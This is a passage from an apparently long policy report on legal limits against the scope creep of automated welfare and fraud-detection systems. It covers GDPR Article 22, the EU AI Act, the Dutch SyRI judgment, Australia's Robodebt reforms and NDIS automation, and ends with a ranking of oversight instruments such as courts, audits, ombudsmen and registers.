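Courts are unlikely to invalidate a goal such as "reduce improper payments" under this test. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking an intelligible principle only twice, both in 1935. American claimants usually do better to argue that the agency exceeded the law Congress wrote, as the challengers to the SAVE voter checks did. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret such laws for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

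Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel applies a more direct test to software. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which advises departments on preparing bills, says that a computer system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. The law must set out the scope of that authority and make a person, identified by position, responsible for the result. The 2025 version told drafters to list the provisions under which a computer could act. The current note requires only the scope, which a drafter could describe much more broadly.

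### Reusing data for another purpose

European data protection law restricts expansion at an earlier stage, when an agency wants to use old data for a new task. Under the purpose limitation rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, it must consider how closely the old and new purposes are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the people concerned. An agency could probably use a housing claimant's payslips to correct the same claim, but probably not to look for terrorist financing.

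Anyone whose data an agency holds can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. The authority can inspect the agency's systems, fine the agency or forbid a use of the data. But a broad purpose such as "preventing fraud" makes many later uses look compatible with it. A legislature can also authorize an incompatible use if the law is necessary and proportionate to protect certain public interests, such as taxation and social security.

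### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and national laws with suitable safeguards. Dutch law, for example, lets public bodies automate decisions that are necessary for a public task and do not involve profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Robodebt's arithmetic might have qualified for that exception.

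Agencies can try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign what the software proposes. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies might avoid answering for the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

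By the same reasoning, a benefits office might breach Article 22 if its staff nearly always follow a risk score. The Dutch childcare model is a borderline case. Officials left many of the benefits it selected unchanged, so they were not simply following its selections. But selection could delay a payment before anyone had read the file, and a parent could argue that the delay was an automated decision with a significant effect.

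People also need to know why a system reached its result. In February 2025, the same court ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a complex description of an algorithm is not by itself an adequate explanation, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, UK law has generally allowed solely automated decisions, with safeguards, since 5 February 2026, instead of generally prohibiting them. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the UK data regulator thinks a reviewer must understand the basis of the output and have real authority to reject it. Authority alone may not be enough, since most of the testers in Anthropic's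 experiment approved a dangerous command they could have refused.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who may receive, keep or have to repay essential benefits. The developer of such a system must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, and build in logging and human oversight. An agency that gives an AI system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the developer's duties.

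Before using a high-risk system, a public body must also assess how the system will affect fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how the system will be used, for how long and how often, which groups of people it is likely to affect, and who will oversee it. This covers much of what a bounded mandate should contain. The public body must update the assessment when these facts change and send the results to the national supervisor. However, nobody has to approve the assessment, so a public body could record that its system now reaches twice as many people and keep using it.

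These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefits systems and other stand-alone uses. Systems that public authorities are using by then have until August 2030 to comply.

The Act's definition of AI also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging. It would have covered the Dutch risk model, which learned from examples, but not the all-or-nothing repayment rule.

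### How a Dutch court ended SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Its legal basis took effect in 2014. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, could ask the social affairs minister to run it in a particular area. They could combine 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, debts, benefits and health insurance. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, had warned that it was hard to think of any personal data the list left out.

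A separate agency combined the files, replaced people's names with codes and compared the data with a risk model. It then restored the identities of people whose data matched the model and sent their data to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate. If the analysts also thought someone should be investigated, they produced a *risk report*, which the participating bodies could use and the government could keep for up to two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person about the report.

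Several civil rights groups sued the state, and a trade union joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to do it. But under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, any interference with the right to private life must fairly balance that right against the public interest. The court thought a risk report affected people significantly even though it imposed no penalty.

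The state's main problem was that it would not disclose SyRI's risk model or indicators, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection. It described SyRI as a fairly simple comparison of data, but the court could not check this, and the law allowed more advanced methods. No one could check whether the model discriminated, which was a particular concern because the state had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The court also found that projects could begin without adequate independent review of whether they needed so much data.

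The court therefore held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 and was not binding. It did not forbid the government from linking data in other ways or order it to publish the risk models. It also did not decide whether SyRI made automated decisions under Article 22.

The government did not appeal, but the judgment applied only to the SyRI legislation, and the tax authority used its childcare risk model for another five months. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, reported in 2022 that officials had kept using a slightly adapted version of SyRI in some poor neighbourhoods.

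Parliament considered a bill to let named partnerships of public bodies, some including private ones, share data about crime and fraud. Critics called it "Super SyRI", and the data protection authority urged the Senate to reject it. The Senate passed it in June 2024. The SyRI judgment did not end the government's interest in combining data. But Parliament approved this expansion openly, since the act names the partnerships and their purposes.

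### What has Australia changed since Robodebt?

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made seven recommendations that bear directly on scope. The government accepted all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle, in a reply that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published in November 2023.

| Recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| 11.1: Document which groups a compliance programme excludes, and build the exclusions into its technical specifications | Accepted |
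| 15.1: State whether each new proposal needs a change in the law | Accepted; Cabinet procedures to change |
| 15.2: Attach any legal advice on that question | Accepted in principle; summaries instead of full advice |
| 15.3: State whether the government's own solicitor has agreed with the advice | Accepted |
| 16.1: Get legal advice on the whole data exchange with the tax office | Accepted; outside lawyers found the current exchanges lawful |
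| 17.1: Consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with review rights and published rules | Promised to develop a framework |
| 17.2: Consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions | Accepted at least in principle |

The change to recommendation 15.2 matters most for mandate creep. The government argued, probably rightly, that ministers would find short summaries more useful than whole legal opinions. But a department that wants its proposal approved could leave legal warnings out of a summary, just as Robodebt's disappeared between one draft and the next. The statement required by recommendation 15.3 offers some protection, because it would show whether a lawyer outside the department had agreed.

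Progress on the framework has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform*. Gadens' *Government announces AI consumer safety priorities* reports that the next major announcement came on 20 July 2026, when ministers again promised a framework for federal agencies. The Attorney-General's Department's *AI Consumer safety priorities* includes no deadline or draft rules.

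Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. Agencies would have to assess risks in advance, explain automated decisions to the people affected and let staff override high-risk systems, and the Ombudsman could audit them. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026).

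Kate Chaney's main example is a tool that determines how much aged-care funding people receive. For most of a year, staff could not override it even when they thought the result was wrong, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) adds that the government changed this only after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, and then only for results that were "clearly incorrect". Chaney is arguing for a bill, but staff being unable to correct an obvious mistake is a problem whether or not one supports it.

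Parliament has also widened the use of automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which had 774,456 participants in March 2026. The bill that permitted automated decisions was mainly meant to slow spending growth, and the budget projected a reduction of A$37.8 billion over four years, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

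In a 2026 article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sarah Sacher objected that the bill expressly allowed computers to make decisions involving "discretion" and "evaluative" judgment. As introduced, the bill also replaced the usual internal review of automated decisions with a power for the agency's head to intervene.

Amendments added some protection. The agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). Under stronger rules on debts, described in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must tell participants that a debt exists and why, give them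 28 days to respond, and then explain any decision to recover it. These rules would have helped Robodebt's victims, but they do not stop the agency from automating decisions that call for judgment.

The Senate passed the NDIS changes by 28 votes to 12, according to InDaily Queensland's *Sweeping NDIS changes get the green light* (2026). Large savings targets and powers to automate have appeared together before, but this time Parliament voted for both. Automation within the act's terms is therefore not mandate creep. It will also be harder to challenge as *ultra vires*, because the agency now has an express power to automate.

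### How oversight worked when people tried it

The royal commission recommended legally requiring agencies to assist the Ombudsman, and giving the Ombudsman a power like the Auditor-General's to obtain information, because an official had misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt. The government promised legislation. But the Ombudsman had seen the critical legal advice in 2017, so more documents would have helped only if someone had also compared officials' explanations with what the software did. Even a critical report would not have forced the department to stop, because the Ombudsman can only make recommendations.

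The tribunal could set debts aside, but only for people who appealed. The royal commission recommended publishing important first-level rulings on social security and bringing significant ones to the attention of senior officials. Publication would have let a recipient's lawyer use rulings that other recipients had won.

An agency can also keep people from reaching a tribunal by delaying its decision. Under the NDIS amendments, if the agency does not decide within 90 days whether to reassess someone's support, the law treats the request as refused, so the person can seek a review.

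Poland's ombudsman, unlike Australia's, could challenge an automated system in court. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer profile to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The ombudsman took the system to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, had to determine what data the system used. The government abandoned the profiling the next year.

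Audits have stopped systems indirectly. In 2021 Rotterdam's Court of Audit warned that the model the city used to choose welfare recipients for investigation could produce biased results. The city stopped using it later that year. Auditors can examine a system themselves, which makes them harder to mislead than an investigator who relies on letters from the department. But they usually cannot order a city to act, so Rotterdam could have kept its model.

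Public registers have been less effective. An entry shows that a system exists but does not limit what the system does, and a register is only as complete as agencies make it. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only about 5 per cent of them in the public Algorithm Register. In Australia, at least 23 agencies automate decisions but only four say so explicitly on their websites, according to figures on Chaney's site.

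The British government has relied partly on a register. Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making* reports that the government resisted a bill for closer scrutiny of public-sector algorithms because it thought its transparency standard and data reforms already covered the concerns. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law on AI as "patchy and confused". Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, also found that no single body coordinates regulation, which leaves some people without redress.

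A register can still help someone start a case. The groups that challenged SyRI could do so because a published law described the system. Parents in the Dutch childcare scandal had no such description of the risk model or the fraud list.

### Do strict limits delay payments and protect fraudsters?

Agencies have a reasonable case against strict limits. Automation can pay people sooner and apply the rules more consistently, as even Chaney accepts. It can also find fraud that staff would miss. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions estimates that its models for detecting fraud in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could save around £1.6 billion by 2030–31, according to techUK, an industry body.

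That figure is a forecast by the department that runs the models, and Robodebt's designers also forecast large savings. But even if the models save only half as much, banning them would be expensive.

The objection about delay is strongest against rules that require a person to review everything. Suppose an office handles a million claims a year, and its software proposes to refuse or reduce 30,000 of them. If an officer needs half an hour to review each one, the work takes 15,000 hours, which is a year's work for ten full-time staff at 1,500 hours each. The office can pay the other 970,000 claims immediately. Reviewing all million would take more than 330 staff and probably delay many rent payments. A law can therefore allow software to grant benefits while requiring a person to approve refusals, reductions and debts.

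A rule that requires direct evidence protects people who cannot prove their innocence, but it will also miss some fraud by people who have hidden the evidence well. Legislators have to decide how much fraud to tolerate in exchange for fewer false accusations. Publishing every detail of a fraud model could help people evade it, as the Dutch government argued about SyRI. An agency could address that concern by showing the details to a court or auditor in confidence, while telling the public what data the model uses and what a high score can lead to.

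### Ranking the instruments

The table ranks the instruments by how likely each is to stop an agency that does not want to stop. The ranking is a judgment based on a few cases.

| Instrument | Speed | Reach | Dependence on the agency's candour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Court ruling on legal power or rights | Slow, often years | Everyone subject to the same law or practice | Low when the dispute is about what the law requires |
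| 2. Order by a data protection authority | Slow, often years | One agency's use of the data | Moderate: inspectors can examine systems |
| 3. Requirement for express legal authority | Fast: applies before the system starts | The whole programme | High: legislators rely on the agency's description |
| 4. Independent audit | Months or longer | One system or many, but usually only advice | Moderate: auditors can test systems |
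| 5. Individual appeal | Weeks or months | Usually one person | Moderate: the person needs notice and reasons |
| 6. Ombudsman's investigation | Often months | A whole programme, but usually only advice | High without independent testing |
| 7. AI Act impact assessment | Fast once in force: before first use | High-risk AI only | High: the agency writes it |
| 8. Public register | Fast if the entry is current | Many systems, but no power to stop them | Very high |

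Courts are the most effective at enforcing limits, but they are slow. SyRI's legal basis stood for six years before a judge rejected it, and Robodebt ran for more than four years. The Ombudsman reported on Robodebt within months of the first public outcry but did not stop it.

Secrecy can count against an agency in court, as it did against the Dutch state over SyRI. But agencies can avoid a ruling by settling with the person suing, as Human Services tried to do with Masterton.

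An agency would find this harder if individual appeals reached a court more reliably. When a tribunal rejects an agency's method, a law could require the agency either to appeal within a fixed time or to stop using the method on everyone else. Under such a law, Human Services would have had to defend averaging before a judge or give it up after first losing a case.
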